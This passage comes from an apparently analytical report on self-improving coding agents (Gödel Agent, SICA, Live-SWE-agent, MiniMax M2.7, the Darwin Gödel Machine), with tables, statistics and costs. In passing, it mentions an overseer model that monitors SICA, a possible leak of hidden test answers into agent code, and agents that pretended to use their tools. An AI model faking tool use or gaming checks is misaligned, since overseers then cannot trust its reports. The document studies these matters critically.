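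Yin and colleagues also tested the agent on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. In one run, the agent failed six times to improve its use of the language model. It then replaced the model with an ordinary program that tries the possible combinations, and its accuracy rose to 100%. In several other runs, it kept the language model and gained more than 10 points by checking answers with code and more than 15 by trying again with additional data.

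Strong starting policies leveled off quickly after small gains, while weak ones gained more but took longer. None of the weaker starts surpassed the results from tree of thought, a known method that explores several lines of reasoning. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current language models, which they think can hardly invent anything better than the best published methods.

The run with the search program suggests another reading. Its scaffold reached 100% on the Game of 24 without any change to the base models, so a run that leveled off lower had missed an available design, not reached the ceiling for the task. The Game of 24 is a special case because a short program can solve it completely, and no such program exists for reading comprehension. But the result shows that the ceiling can depend on what the model can program as well as what it can answer directly.

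### What a bad edit can damage

Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on MGSM to see how often self-editing goes wrong. Accuracy dropped temporarily in 92 trials. Four ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the routine it needed for further edits. In 14, the final policy was worse than the initial one.

In Meta Agent Search, a bad design uses up one iteration but cannot change the meta-agent. It stays in the archive with its low score, where it can clutter the meta-agent's later prompts. The starting agents also stay in the archive, so the final choice can never score below them on the search questions. Gödel Agent has no fixed outer program. It has to detect a decline and restore an earlier version itself, using the same routine that a bad edit may have damaged. An outer program that the agent could not edit could probably have prevented most of the 14 bad endings by storing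 every version and returning the best one.

Crashes are easy to spot, but an edit can also leave the routine running and make it worse at choosing the next edit, which no error message would reveal. In STOP, for example, GPT-3.5 produced an improver that returned every program unchanged. Yin and colleagues suggest this kind of problem may also develop gradually, as the agent's code becomes too complex for the agent to understand well enough to improve. They did not test when this would happen.

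Despite these risks, Gödel Agent has the advantage that its editor can improve, while the designer in Meta Agent Search stays fixed. During the Game of 24 runs, the agent made changes to its own improvement routine that sound useful, adding more detailed error analysis, better logs and the ability to work on several changes in parallel. Yin and colleagues did not test the old and new routines on the same policy, so the higher scores could come entirely from better policies. Zhang and colleagues later compared a fixed designer with a self-editing one on coding tasks.

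## One line of successive versions: SICA and Live-SWE-agent

Gödel Agent edited its own code to get better at reading, math and science questions. Doing well on such questions does not make an agent a better programmer, so a good edit gave it little help with the next one. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, by Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison, introduced SICA, which practices on programming tasks instead. The researchers hoped that better coding would lead to better edits, so that the gains would compound.

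### SICA's loop

SICA's archive holds every version of the agent with its test results. Each iteration has four steps:

1. SICA runs the newest version on all the benchmarks and stores the results.
2. It selects the version with the best results so far.
3. That version reads through the archive, decides on an improvement and edits its own code.
4. The edited code becomes the newest version.

In SICA, the selected version edits its own code to produce the next version, whereas Meta Agent Search uses the same designer throughout. SICA can recover from a bad edit because the next iteration starts from the best version, not the latest. It never builds on a mediocre version that contains one good idea, although the editor can still find that idea in the archive. Zhang and colleagues later compared this greedy rule with a branching search.

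The seed agent has a main agent that delegates to three sub-agents, for coding, general problem solving and reasoning, and does no programming itself. When a sub-agent finishes, it returns a short result and discards the rest of its work. This keeps the main agent's context manageable during an editing session, which can last about an hour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs most of these agents, and OpenAI's o3-mini runs the reasoning sub-agent.

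Another language model, the overseer, checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has wandered off its task. It can send the agent a message or cancel its work. It also watches for a mistake specific to self-editing. After rewriting one of its tools, the agent may try to test it by calling it, but the running program still contains the old tool. The overseer then tells the agent to start a separate copy of the new version and test that.

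### How SICA ranks its versions

Robeyns and colleagues wanted an agent that was cheap and fast as well as accurate. For a task with score s (between 0 and 1), cost c and running time t, the utility is

U = 0.5·s + 0.25·(1 − min(1, c/$10)) + 0.25·(1 − min(1, t/300 s)).

SICA stops any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its utility. An agent that solves a task in 120 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 for the solution, 0.2 for cost and 0.15 for time, a total of 0.85. One that fails with the same time and cost gets 0.35. An agent that gives up immediately and spends nothing gets 0.5, the same as one that solves the task for $10 just before the time limit.

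Under this formula, an agent can raise its utility a lot without solving more tasks. SWE-bench Verified is one of four benchmarks in the main run. If all four count equally, a gain of 36 percentage points on it raises the utility by 0.045, and so does saving $1.80 or 54 seconds per task.

### Fifteen iterations

The main run used 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, whose problems resemble those of programming contests. The tasks stayed the same throughout. Robeyns and colleagues also used two benchmarks they created. In one, the agent has to edit a file to match a later version from the project's history. In the other, it has to find where a project defines a given name, such as a function's.

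The table's last column is an estimate calculated from the published averages. It gives the four benchmarks equal weight and ignores the timeout penalty, so it is only a rough guide to which version SICA selected.

| Iteration | SWE-bench (%) | Running best (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | File editing (%) | Finding definitions (%) | Cost per task ($) | Time per task (s) | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
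| 0 | 17 | 17 | 65 | 82 | 35 | 1.91 | 130 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 14 | 17 | 62 | 87 | 32 | 1.71 | 124 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 17 | 17 | 58 | 92 | 31 | 2.45 | 151 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 22 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 33 | 1.84 | 127 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 38 | 38 | 54 | 88 | 31 | 2.70 | 148 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 30 | 38 | 59 | 89 | 31 | 2.17 | 135 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 37 | 38 | 64 | 96 | 31 | 2.21 | 134 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 33 | 38 | 58 | 92 | 35 | 2.15 | 135 | 0.61 |
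| 8 | 27 | 38 | 64 | 93 | 33 | 2.03 | 129 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 47 | 47 | 61 | 88 | 40 | 2.03 | 126 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 46 | 47 | 66 | 87 | 41 | 1.77 | 107 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 44 | 47 | 70 | 89 | 43 | 2.25 | 130 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 44 | 47 | 64 | 91 | 38 | 1.58 | 104 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 27 | 47 | 61 | 86 | 40 | 1.66 | 113 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 53 | 53 | 67 | 94 | 34 | 2.20 | 117 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 51 | 53 | 71 | 91 | 40 | 1.70 | 115 | 0.68 |

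The SWE-bench scores average 17.5% over iterations 0 to 3, 33% over iterations 4 to 8 and about 45% over iterations 9 to 15. Most of the rise comes in two jumps, at iterations 4 and 9. The second jump coincides with a new tool for finding definitions in Python code, which also raised the score on that benchmark.

Scores on LiveCodeBench improved much less, averaging 62%, 60% and 66% over the same three stretches. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so better tools for searching and editing a large project help little with them.

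SICA chose which version to edit next based on more than its SWE-bench score. Version 4 raised that score from 22% to 38%, but it lost ten points on LiveCodeBench and cost more per task. Its estimated utility is lower than version 3's, so SICA probably went back to version 3. Version 14 has the highest SWE-bench score but a lower estimated utility than version 12. By these estimates, version 15 is only seven edits from the seed agent, through versions 1, 3, 6, 9, 10 and 12. Some of the estimated utilities are so close that the true lineage may be different.

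### What 50 tasks can establish

The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 7 points for a score near 50% on 50 tasks. The rise from 17% to 53% is about four times its standard error, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

The smaller changes in score are harder to judge. The 7 points include both luck in which tasks were sampled and luck in how well the agent did on them in that run. Every version faced the same 50 tasks, so only the second kind of luck can change their order. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which introduces a bug-fixing agent, reports how much scores varied when three agents each attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro five times. The standard deviation was between 2.0 and 3.4 points. SICA's scores may have varied more because it used older models and a tight time limit.

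If SICA's scores varied by a similar amount, the fall to 27% at iteration 13 was probably real. The score dropped 17 points from version 12, over three times the difference expected between two runs of the same agent. Either the edit made the agent worse or something went wrong in the test. The drop did no lasting damage, because SICA could return to version 12 for the next edit.

Luck could explain the peak of 53%. Apart from version 13, the versions from iteration 9 onward scored 47, 46, 44, 44, 53 and 51%. These scores have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, not much more than that of repeated runs of a single agent. If all six versions had a true score of 47.5%, the highest measured score would typically be around 52%. The two highest scores came last, so SICA may still have been improving, but two scores are too few to distinguish slow improvement from a plateau that began at iteration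 9.

The run cost about $7,000, or some $470 per iteration. Testing all 16 versions on another 150 SWE-bench tasks would have halved the standard error and, at the average of about $2 per task, added about $4,800 to the cost.

The same 50 tasks guided the search and supplied the final scores, so the table has no held-out result. It also covers only one run. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, and that a run that started with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often continued with variations on it. A second run could therefore have turned out quite differently. They also had trouble getting the agent to propose ideas that were both new and feasible, and each bad idea took up a long editing session and a full round of tests.

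The low starting score of 17% also makes the improvement look larger than it was, because some of the gain came from overcoming a time limit that the researchers had set. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that this five-minute limit held the seed agent below what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do, especially on long SWE-bench tasks. They attribute much of the initial improvement to features that made editing faster and cheaper. These features let the agent finish more tasks in time, but they would matter less on the usual form of the benchmark.

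The table also does not show that SICA became better at editing itself, because Robeyns and colleagues did not have the seed agent attempt the later edits for comparison.

### A run that barely improved

In another run, Robeyns and colleagues used AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, and GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA. Both depend more on reasoning than on tools. The seed agent averaged 76% on the two, and several iterations of self-editing barely raised the score. The edits included a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and several ways of checking an answer.

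The researchers describe this as saturation, meaning that a scaffold can add little when the base model already does well. But o3-mini alone, at high effort, averages 83% (87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond). The seed agent used o3-mini as its reasoning sub-agent and still scored seven points lower. A scaffold that only forwarded each question to o3-mini at high effort and returned its answer should have done better than the seed. So a score of at least 83% was probably achievable, and the run leveled off below that.

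The gap is more puzzling because, according to the run's records, the main agent often did just pass the question to the reasoning sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the agent's crude aids to reasoning interfered with the model's own reasoning. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in one long chain of thought, and a scaffold that imposes its own steps may interrupt that chain. They did not test this by removing the aids. The explanation also fits the later versions better than the seed, because two of the aids they suspect were added only at iterations 4 and 6.

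This evidence suggests that whether a scaffold helps depends on what the model lacks. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to navigate large projects within five minutes, and better tools made that easier. Competition problems are only a few lines long, and o3-mini mainly needed to work on them without interference from the scaffold.

### Tools for a single issue

SICA does its search in advance and then uses one finished agent for every task. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, object that such an agent may suit only the benchmark and the model it evolved with. Their agent, Live-SWE-agent, starts each task with almost no tools and writes the ones it needs as it works.

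Live-SWE-agent is a small modification of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. Xia and colleagues left the main loop alone and changed two pieces of text. The opening prompt now includes instructions for writing tools as Python scripts and encouragement to do so. After each command, the agent also receives a short reminder to review its work and consider whether a new tool would help. The agent can run a saved script like any other command, or rewrite it.

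One typical tool edits files and prints a warning if the text to be replaced does not exist. The standard shell command for replacing text, sed, reports success even in that case, so an agent can believe it has fixed a line that it never changed. Other tools are made for a single issue. While working on a library catalog, the agent wrote a script to display MARC files, which store publication records in a format that is hard to read raw. Xia and colleagues argue that nobody could have known at the outset that this issue would need such a script, and that a large set of ready-made tools might confuse the agent.

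On SWE-bench Verified, tool writing helped with all four models they tested on the full benchmark:

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Live-SWE-agent (%) | Cost per issue, mini ($) | Cost per issue, Live ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 75.4 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

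The gains are between 3 and 5 points. Each could be partly luck, but four gains in a row on 500 tasks are probably not all luck. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent, which has about 7,000 lines of code and hand-made tools, had solved 43.6% with the same model. That difference is small enough to be chance, but a few paragraphs of prompt still did about as well as a much larger hand-made scaffold.

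To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Xia and colleagues ran three versions of the agent on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The plain agent solved 62%. With the opening instructions but no reminders, it solved 64%, and with both it solved 76%. The reminders only raised the number of tools per issue from 2.9 to 3.3. The reminders may have led to better-suited tools, as the researchers believe, or the reminder to reflect may have helped by itself.

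The size of the effect is doubtful. The full method gained 14 points over the plain agent on these 50 tasks, but only 4.8 points with the same model on all 500. SICA's table also uses a sample of 50 tasks.

### Gains that come and go with the model

Xia and colleagues tested other models on the same 50 tasks. GPT-5-nano, the weakest, fell from 44% to 14% because it often misunderstood the purpose of the tools and got stuck in a loop. GPT-5 rose from 60% to 68%, and two older Claude models gained four and six points. Xia and colleagues concluded that the method should become more useful as models improve. Two years earlier, self-improvement in STOP had likewise helped GPT-4 and harmed weaker models.

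Later tests do not support this. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), Live-SWE-agent scored 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 76.8% for mini-SWE-agent. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Live-SWE-agent fell to 71.2%, while mini-SWE-agent fell only to 75.6%.

*SWE-Doctor* compared the two agents with five models from 2026. On the 436 bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent averaged 71.8% and mini-SWE-agent 73.7%. Live-SWE-agent scored lower with three of the models, the same with one and higher only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, by less than a point. On 107 harder bug fixes from SWE-Bench Pro, it averaged slightly higher, 51.4% to 50.5%.

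Both works present a competing agent that performs best, so the researchers had little incentive to get the best results from Live-SWE-agent, but they had no such reason to favor mini-SWE-agent over it. Live-SWE-agent's 2025 advantage seems to have mostly disappeared, possibly because newer models write helper scripts without prompting when they need them, and the constant reminders only distract them. *AgentSPEX* offers a more general explanation, that agents whose prompts and control code are closely tied together are sensitive to changes in a model's behavior.

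The repeated runs in *SWE-Doctor* are a reason not to read too much into any one of these comparisons. In a single run on 50 tasks, Live-SWE-agent solved 40% and mini-SWE-agent solved 44%. Averaged over five runs on 50 tasks, Live-SWE-agent solved more, with 45.2% compared to 42.4% for mini-SWE-agent.

### The price of evolving in advance

Compared with SICA and its successors, Live-SWE-agent looks like a bargain. Xia and colleagues took published results for three self-improving agents on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and added their own:

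| Agent | Solved (%) | Computation before the first task (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0 | none given ("infinite loop") |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 512 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 65.0 | 0 |

Live-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Much of that lead may come from Live-SWE-agent's starting point, the plain mini-SWE-agent, which the table leaves out. Starting from a good simple agent can do more for the final score than hundreds of hours of evolution from a weaker one, and mini-SWE-agent solved 59.8% of the full benchmark even with GPT-5-mini.

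Live-SWE-agent takes no hours of preparation, but it writes its tools again for every issue, which added about 12 cents per issue with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A search as expensive as SICA's would have to replace tool writing on about 58,000 issues to pay for itself, assuming the finished agent worked equally well. A large company might handle that many issues, but the base model would probably be obsolete by then.

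### No curve across generations

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when it finishes an issue and starts the next one with its original prompt and shell. If it wrote an editing tool for the first issue, it may write nearly the same tool again for the second. Xia and colleagues describe saving tools for later tasks as future work.

Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on the definition. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), requires an agent to keep and reuse an update but allows the reuse to happen within a single task, and it cites Live-SWE-agent as an example. This report counts a change as self-modification only if it outlasts the task, and none of Live-SWE-agent's changes do.

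Live-SWE-agent has no curve across generations on either definition, because every issue begins with generation 0. The 500th issue should therefore go no better than the first, apart from differences in difficulty. Its 77.4% is the score of one fixed scaffold, written by people, that instructs the model to make tools. The comparison with mini-SWE-agent measures how much that instruction helps, but doesn't show whether repeated rounds of self-modification keep producing gains.

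If the agent saved its tools, its changes would carry over to later work, but it would not necessarily keep improving. Tools for editing, viewing and searching files recur across projects, so saving them would spare the agent some work. Specialized ones like the MARC script would rarely be used outside their own project. If Xia and colleagues are right that too many tools can mislead an agent, it would also have to learn which ones to discard. Zhou and colleagues point out that storing an update does not by itself show that the agent has improved. Researchers have to compare the updated agent with the earlier one on later work.

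### A hundred rounds at MiniMax

The longest run of this kind is by the Chinese AI developer MiniMax. In the announcement of its model M2.7, the company says that M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving an internal scaffold for programming, without human help. In each round, M2.7 analyzed failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, reran the tests, and kept or reverted the change after comparing the results. This is a single line of versions like SICA's, but more than six times as long.

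The changes that worked were modest. M2.7 searched for better sampling parameters, the settings that control how random and how repetitive a model's output is. It also wrote more specific workflow guidelines and added a check that detects when the agent is stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports that performance on its internal tests rose by 30%.

That figure is hard to interpret because MiniMax gives no starting score. If the scaffold began at 40%, an increase of 30% could mean a final score of 52% or, if MiniMax meant percentage points, 70%. The company also doesn't show how the score changed from round to round, so the whole gain may have come in the first ten rounds or built up steadily over all hundred. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report on the models, repeats the figure without adding these details. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, thinks there is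 too little information for anyone outside the company to reproduce the result.

The number of tasks and a held-out score are also missing, and they matter more when a run is long. If luck moves each score by about 3 points, the best of 100 equally good versions would typically score about 7 points above its true level. A loop that keeps whatever scores higher would therefore accept some useless changes. A 30% gain is probably too large to be all luck, but testing on fresh tasks would show how much of it is real.

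It is also unclear whether M2.7 was editing itself. MiniMax writes that M2.7 optimized "a model's programming performance on an internal scaffold", but this does not establish whether M2.7 was itself running in the scaffold it edited. If it was not, the run resembles Meta Agent Search more than SICA. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* calls the process recursive because the model improved infrastructure that later rounds of development would use.

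The technical report's most direct evidence of self-evolution comes from a different experiment, in which M2.7 entered 22 machine learning competitions from the MLE Bench Lite benchmark, with 24 hours for each. After every attempt, it wrote notes and a critique of its result, then used both in the next attempt. Over three trials, it won medals in 66.6% of the competitions on average, and its medal rate rose steadily over the 24 hours. However, these were repeated attempts at the same competitions, so the rise could come from better solutions alone. It does not show that the agent would start a new competition any better than before.

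## A branching archive of versions: the Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always edits the version with the best results so far, even if those results were due to luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) stores every version that still works and can branch from any of them, including versions that scored below their parents. Zhang and colleagues modeled it on Darwinian evolution. They also ran it without the archive and without the self-editing to see whether each helps.

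### One iteration

The archive starts with only the seed agent and its two simple tools. Each iteration adds at most one new version:

1. The outer program draws a parent from the archive at random, favoring versions with high scores and few children.
2. It usually picks a task that the parent failed. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reads the log of that attempt and proposes one improvement to the agent.
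3. The parent receives the proposal as if it were an issue in an ordinary software project, and edits its own code to resolve it. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it can still edit code.
5. A working child joins the archive, whatever its score. The program discards a broken one.

In step 2, o1's prompt includes the hidden tests and their results, which the agent did not see, so a solution could in principle leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues therefore required o1 to propose an improvement that is not specific to the issue or the project. They inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no hard-coded solutions.

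In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) reanalyzed the logs that Zhang and colleagues published. On SWE-bench, some edits start from a goal that the designers wrote instead of a failed task, such as avoiding empty answers, coping with the model's randomness or not overfilling its context, the text it can process at once. This happens in 25% to 58% of attempts, depending on which of these problems the parent has. The goals made no visible difference to the scores, which changed by an average of 0.34 points after edits with such a goal and 0.33 after other edits.

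Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes all the edits and solves the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini solves the Polyglot tasks. The instructions to o1 stay the same throughout the run, so only the parent's skill at carrying out a proposal can improve. *Hyperagents*, which has the same first author as the DGM paper, describes the fixed proposal step as a bottleneck.

### Testing in stages

Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so the DGM reserves its longest tests for the strongest agents. A working child is tested on 50 more tasks after the first 10. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it is tested on another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a child is tested on 50 tasks only if it solves more than four of its first ten.

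### The selection formula

For an agent with score α, between 0 and 1, and n working children, the weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n).

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 for weak agents to near 1 for strong ones and is steepest at a score of 50%. The second factor halves the weight after one working child and cuts it to a third after two. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With three agents in the archive, the numbers might look like this:

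| Agent | Score (%) | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 77 |
| B | 50 | 4 | 0.1 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0.047 | 7 |

A and B are equally good, but A is five times as likely as B to be the next parent because the search has not yet built on it. C is unlikely to be chosen, though its chance never falls to zero. If A had ten working children, its weight would drop to 0.045, slightly below C's.

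Broken children don't count toward n. A parent whose edits all fail therefore keeps its full weight, and the search can waste many attempts on it.

The formula also doesn't adjust for the number of tasks behind each score, which is sometimes very small. Suppose a Polyglot agent's true success rate is 20%. It has about a one in eleven chance of solving exactly four of its first ten tasks. It would then miss the cutoff for the longer test and keep a score of 40%, which gives it almost six times the weight that a score of 20% would. According to Rong He, most Polyglot children had only the ten-task test.

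### Eighty iterations on two benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each benchmark and then tried each winner on tasks from outside its own search:

| Winner's search | Test | Seed agent (%) | Winner (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 200 search tasks | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Polyglot | 50 search tasks | 14.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Polyglot | All 225 Polyglot tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
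| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 | 4.5 |

The best agent the search found for SWE-bench had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it made several attempts at a task and chose among them. In 80 iterations, the search caught up with OpenHands, a hand-designed agent that solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same base model. OpenHands was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025.

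The 200 tasks come from only three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: 153 from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. The 50.0% therefore mostly measures how well the agent repairs Django.

On Polyglot, the winner's score fell from 38.0% on the search tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the seed agent's score hardly changed. The search tasks were therefore no easier for the seed than the rest. The winner, unlike the seed, was chosen for its score on those 50 tasks, so its 38.0% probably includes some luck. The drop is about one standard error of a score on 50 tasks.

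The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so even 30.7% may be slightly too high. If the winner solved the same 19 of the 50 search tasks again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. Some of the drop could also come from edits that happen to suit the search tasks, but luck alone is enough to explain it. The SWE-bench score has the same bias, though probably less of it, because it is based on 200 tasks.

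Much of the improvement was nevertheless real. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored twice as high as the seed agent on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its search, and came close to the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent solved only nine more of 200 SWE-bench tasks than the seed agent, a gain that could be due to chance.

Three complete runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which would match final scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on 50 tasks. The search is therefore fairly repeatable on Polyglot. But each run's result is its highest score on the same small set of tasks, and averaging the runs does not remove the upward bias from picking the highest score.

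### Two dips in the winner's lineage

The agent that scored highest on SWE-bench descends from two agents that scored below their parents, one from iteration 4 and one from iteration 56. Each had a later descendant that outperformed all its predecessors. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia, says in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that such low-scoring ancestors had features that led to later breakthroughs.

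A small drop in score from parent to child may just be an unlucky test of a good edit. The DGM gives each agent one round of tests, and Rong He estimates that noise alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points. At the top of that range, a child exactly as good as its parent would score at least 3.3 points lower about one time in six.

An archive helps either way, because it keeps both agents that scored low by chance and agents whose useful ideas need further work. But the dips don't prove that the search had to pass through weaker agents to reach 50%, since another branch might have reached that score without them.

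The second dip also shows that the search was still making progress late in the run and had not yet hit any ceiling. The winner descends from an agent built at iteration 56, so the running-best curve reached its final height in the last 24 iterations.

### Runs with one part removed

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions, each with 80 iterations:

| Version | How it works | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
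|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Any working agent can be the parent and edits itself | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Greedy | The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Fixed designer | The seed agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version without an archive barely improved on SWE-bench and did not improve on Polyglot. It keeps every edit that leaves the agent working, whether or not the edit raises the score, so it shows what self-modification achieves without selection for higher scores. According to Rong He, its working edits on SWE-bench changed the score by only 0.1 points on average. If a typical edit had added more than about half a point, the score would very likely have risen further.

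The greedy version follows SICA's rule. SICA reached 53% with the same main base model, although on different tasks and from a more elaborate seed agent. A greedy search therefore does not have to stall at 40%, and this one may have done so by chance.

The fixed-designer version works like Meta Agent Search, with the seed agent as the designer. It improved early and then leveled off. The comparison with the full DGM is the main evidence that self-improvement matters, since the two versions choose parents the same way and differ only in which agent writes the edits.

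### Whether self-improvement drives the gains

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is essential for continued progress, and Sakana AI writes that it speeds up the system's learning. On SWE-bench, this conclusion rests on one run of each method. The gap between 50.0% and 39.0% is about twice its standard error on 200 tasks, so the two winning agents probably differ in skill. But the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the methods, because a second run of either one could have produced an agent with a different score.

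Rong He simulated how much such runs might vary. In the simulation, the true effect of an edit is zero on average, with helpful and harmful edits balancing out. The size of these effects, the share of broken children and the noise in the tests all come from the logs. Each version went through 2,000 simulated runs on SWE-bench:

| Version | Average effect of a real edit (points) | Actual best score (%) | Typical simulated best (%) | Middle 90% of simulated runs (%) |
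|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | +1.1 | 50 | 51 | 37–65 |
| Fixed designer | −0.7 | 39 | 44 | 31–59 |
| No archive | +0.1 | 23 | 24 | 23–27 |

The simulated agents never get better at editing, yet their performance rises as high as that of the real agents. This happens because the outer program keeps building on the edits that happened to help. The best simulated agents do outperform the seed, but selection produced the improvement. The match does not prove that the real DGM worked this way, since the simulation takes its settings from the same runs it reproduces.

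The simulated ranges for the full DGM and the fixed designer overlap heavily. If the full DGM's range is about right, two runs of the same system would end at least 11 points apart about a third of the time. The three real runs on Polyglot varied far less, which makes the comparison there more convincing. The fixed designer's 28.0% lies well below all three, though it also comes from a single run.

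One clear advantage of self-editing is that it breaks fewer agents. By Zhang and colleagues' count, 41 of the children in the full DGM's SWE-bench run (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 (32.5%) for the fixed designer, so the full DGM had more chances to find a good agent. The difference is larger in the Polyglot logs, at 75% against 23%.

The gap also widened over time. In the first half of the SWE-bench runs, the share of working children was 43% for self-editing agents and 42% for the fixed designer. In the second half, it rose to 55% for self-editing agents and fell to 23% for the fixed designer. A plausible reason is that the seed agent can only overwrite whole files, which becomes riskier as its descendants' code grows longer. Self-editing agents use their improved tools on that same code.

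It is much less clear whether the edits that survive are also better. A typical edit in the full DGM repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. The average effect of an edit was 1.8 points higher than with the fixed designer, a difference no larger than its standard error. Both averages are probably a little too low, because the selection rule favors parents with lucky scores, and their children look worse by comparison. Better agents did not write better edits, and later edits helped less than earlier ones.

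The Polyglot results give another reason to doubt that coding scores track editing skill. The best agent more than doubled the score of o3-mini, which solved the tasks, but raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the edits, by only 1.3 points. Yet self-editing agents on Polyglot produced working children far more often than the seed did.

### How much the diagnosis matters

If o1 correctly identifies why an agent failed a task, the resulting edit should repair that task more often than the agent's other failures. Rong He could test this because the DGM picks the failed task at random. Across both benchmarks and all three versions in the logs, 145 edits qualified for the test. They repaired the chosen task 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance. An advantage of eight percentage points would probably have been detectable in a sample this size.

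The proposals were often generic. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to failures on three different tasks by suggesting that the agent should be able to edit a range of lines instead of a whole file. This was good advice, but almost any failed attempt could have prompted it. Several agents implemented finer-grained editing in different ways and scored very differently, so it helped that the archive allowed more than one attempt at the same idea.

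In other settings, feedback on a failure can steer an edit toward fixing it. In a separate experiment by He, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a failed question and the correct answer. The revision fixed that question 52% of the time and the other failed questions 27% of the time. In the DGM, the parent sees only o1's deliberately general proposal, never the failed task. The test of the DGM's diagnoses also cannot detect an edit that helps with all failures equally, so it does not show that the diagnoses were useless.

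### Two weeks and $22,000

The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of this probably went into testing, since running 60 tasks on each of the 41 working agents comes to roughly $14,000. The better agents also tend to cost more to run than the seed. The fixed-designer and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each because they had fewer working agents to test. They therefore had the same number of iterations as the full DGM but less than half the spending. For $22,000, the fixed designer could have made more than twice as many attempts, although its scores had already levelled off.

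Running the full DGM and the fixed-designer version two more times each on SWE-bench would have cost about $64,000. Repeating the fixed-designer run on Polyglot would have cost much less, since testing an agent on 60 tasks there costs about $5. It also would have been more informative than the third run of the full system was.

In its announcement, Sakana AI says that DGMs "improve themselves the more compute they are provided". The experiments support this only up to 80 iterations, and Zhang and colleagues leave open what a longer run would bring. They once ran the system for 150 iterations, but the goal was to stop agents from pretending to use their tools, and there were only three tasks per agent.

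Judging from the logs, a longer run would probably improve more slowly. Later edits already helped less, and the share of children that work can rise from 43% to at most 100%, which would give the search about 2.3 times as many candidates per attempt. At the original pace and price, a run of 400 iterations would take ten weeks and cost $110,000.

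## Choosing which version to modify next: scores, descendants and shared evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents largely by their own test scores, yet its best agent on SWE-bench descends from two versions that scored below their parents. A score measures how well an agent solves tasks now, but the purpose of choosing a parent is to get good descendants. These can differ because an edit might help the agent solve a few more tasks but leave the code so tangled that later edits break it, or it might lower the score at first but make every later edit easier.

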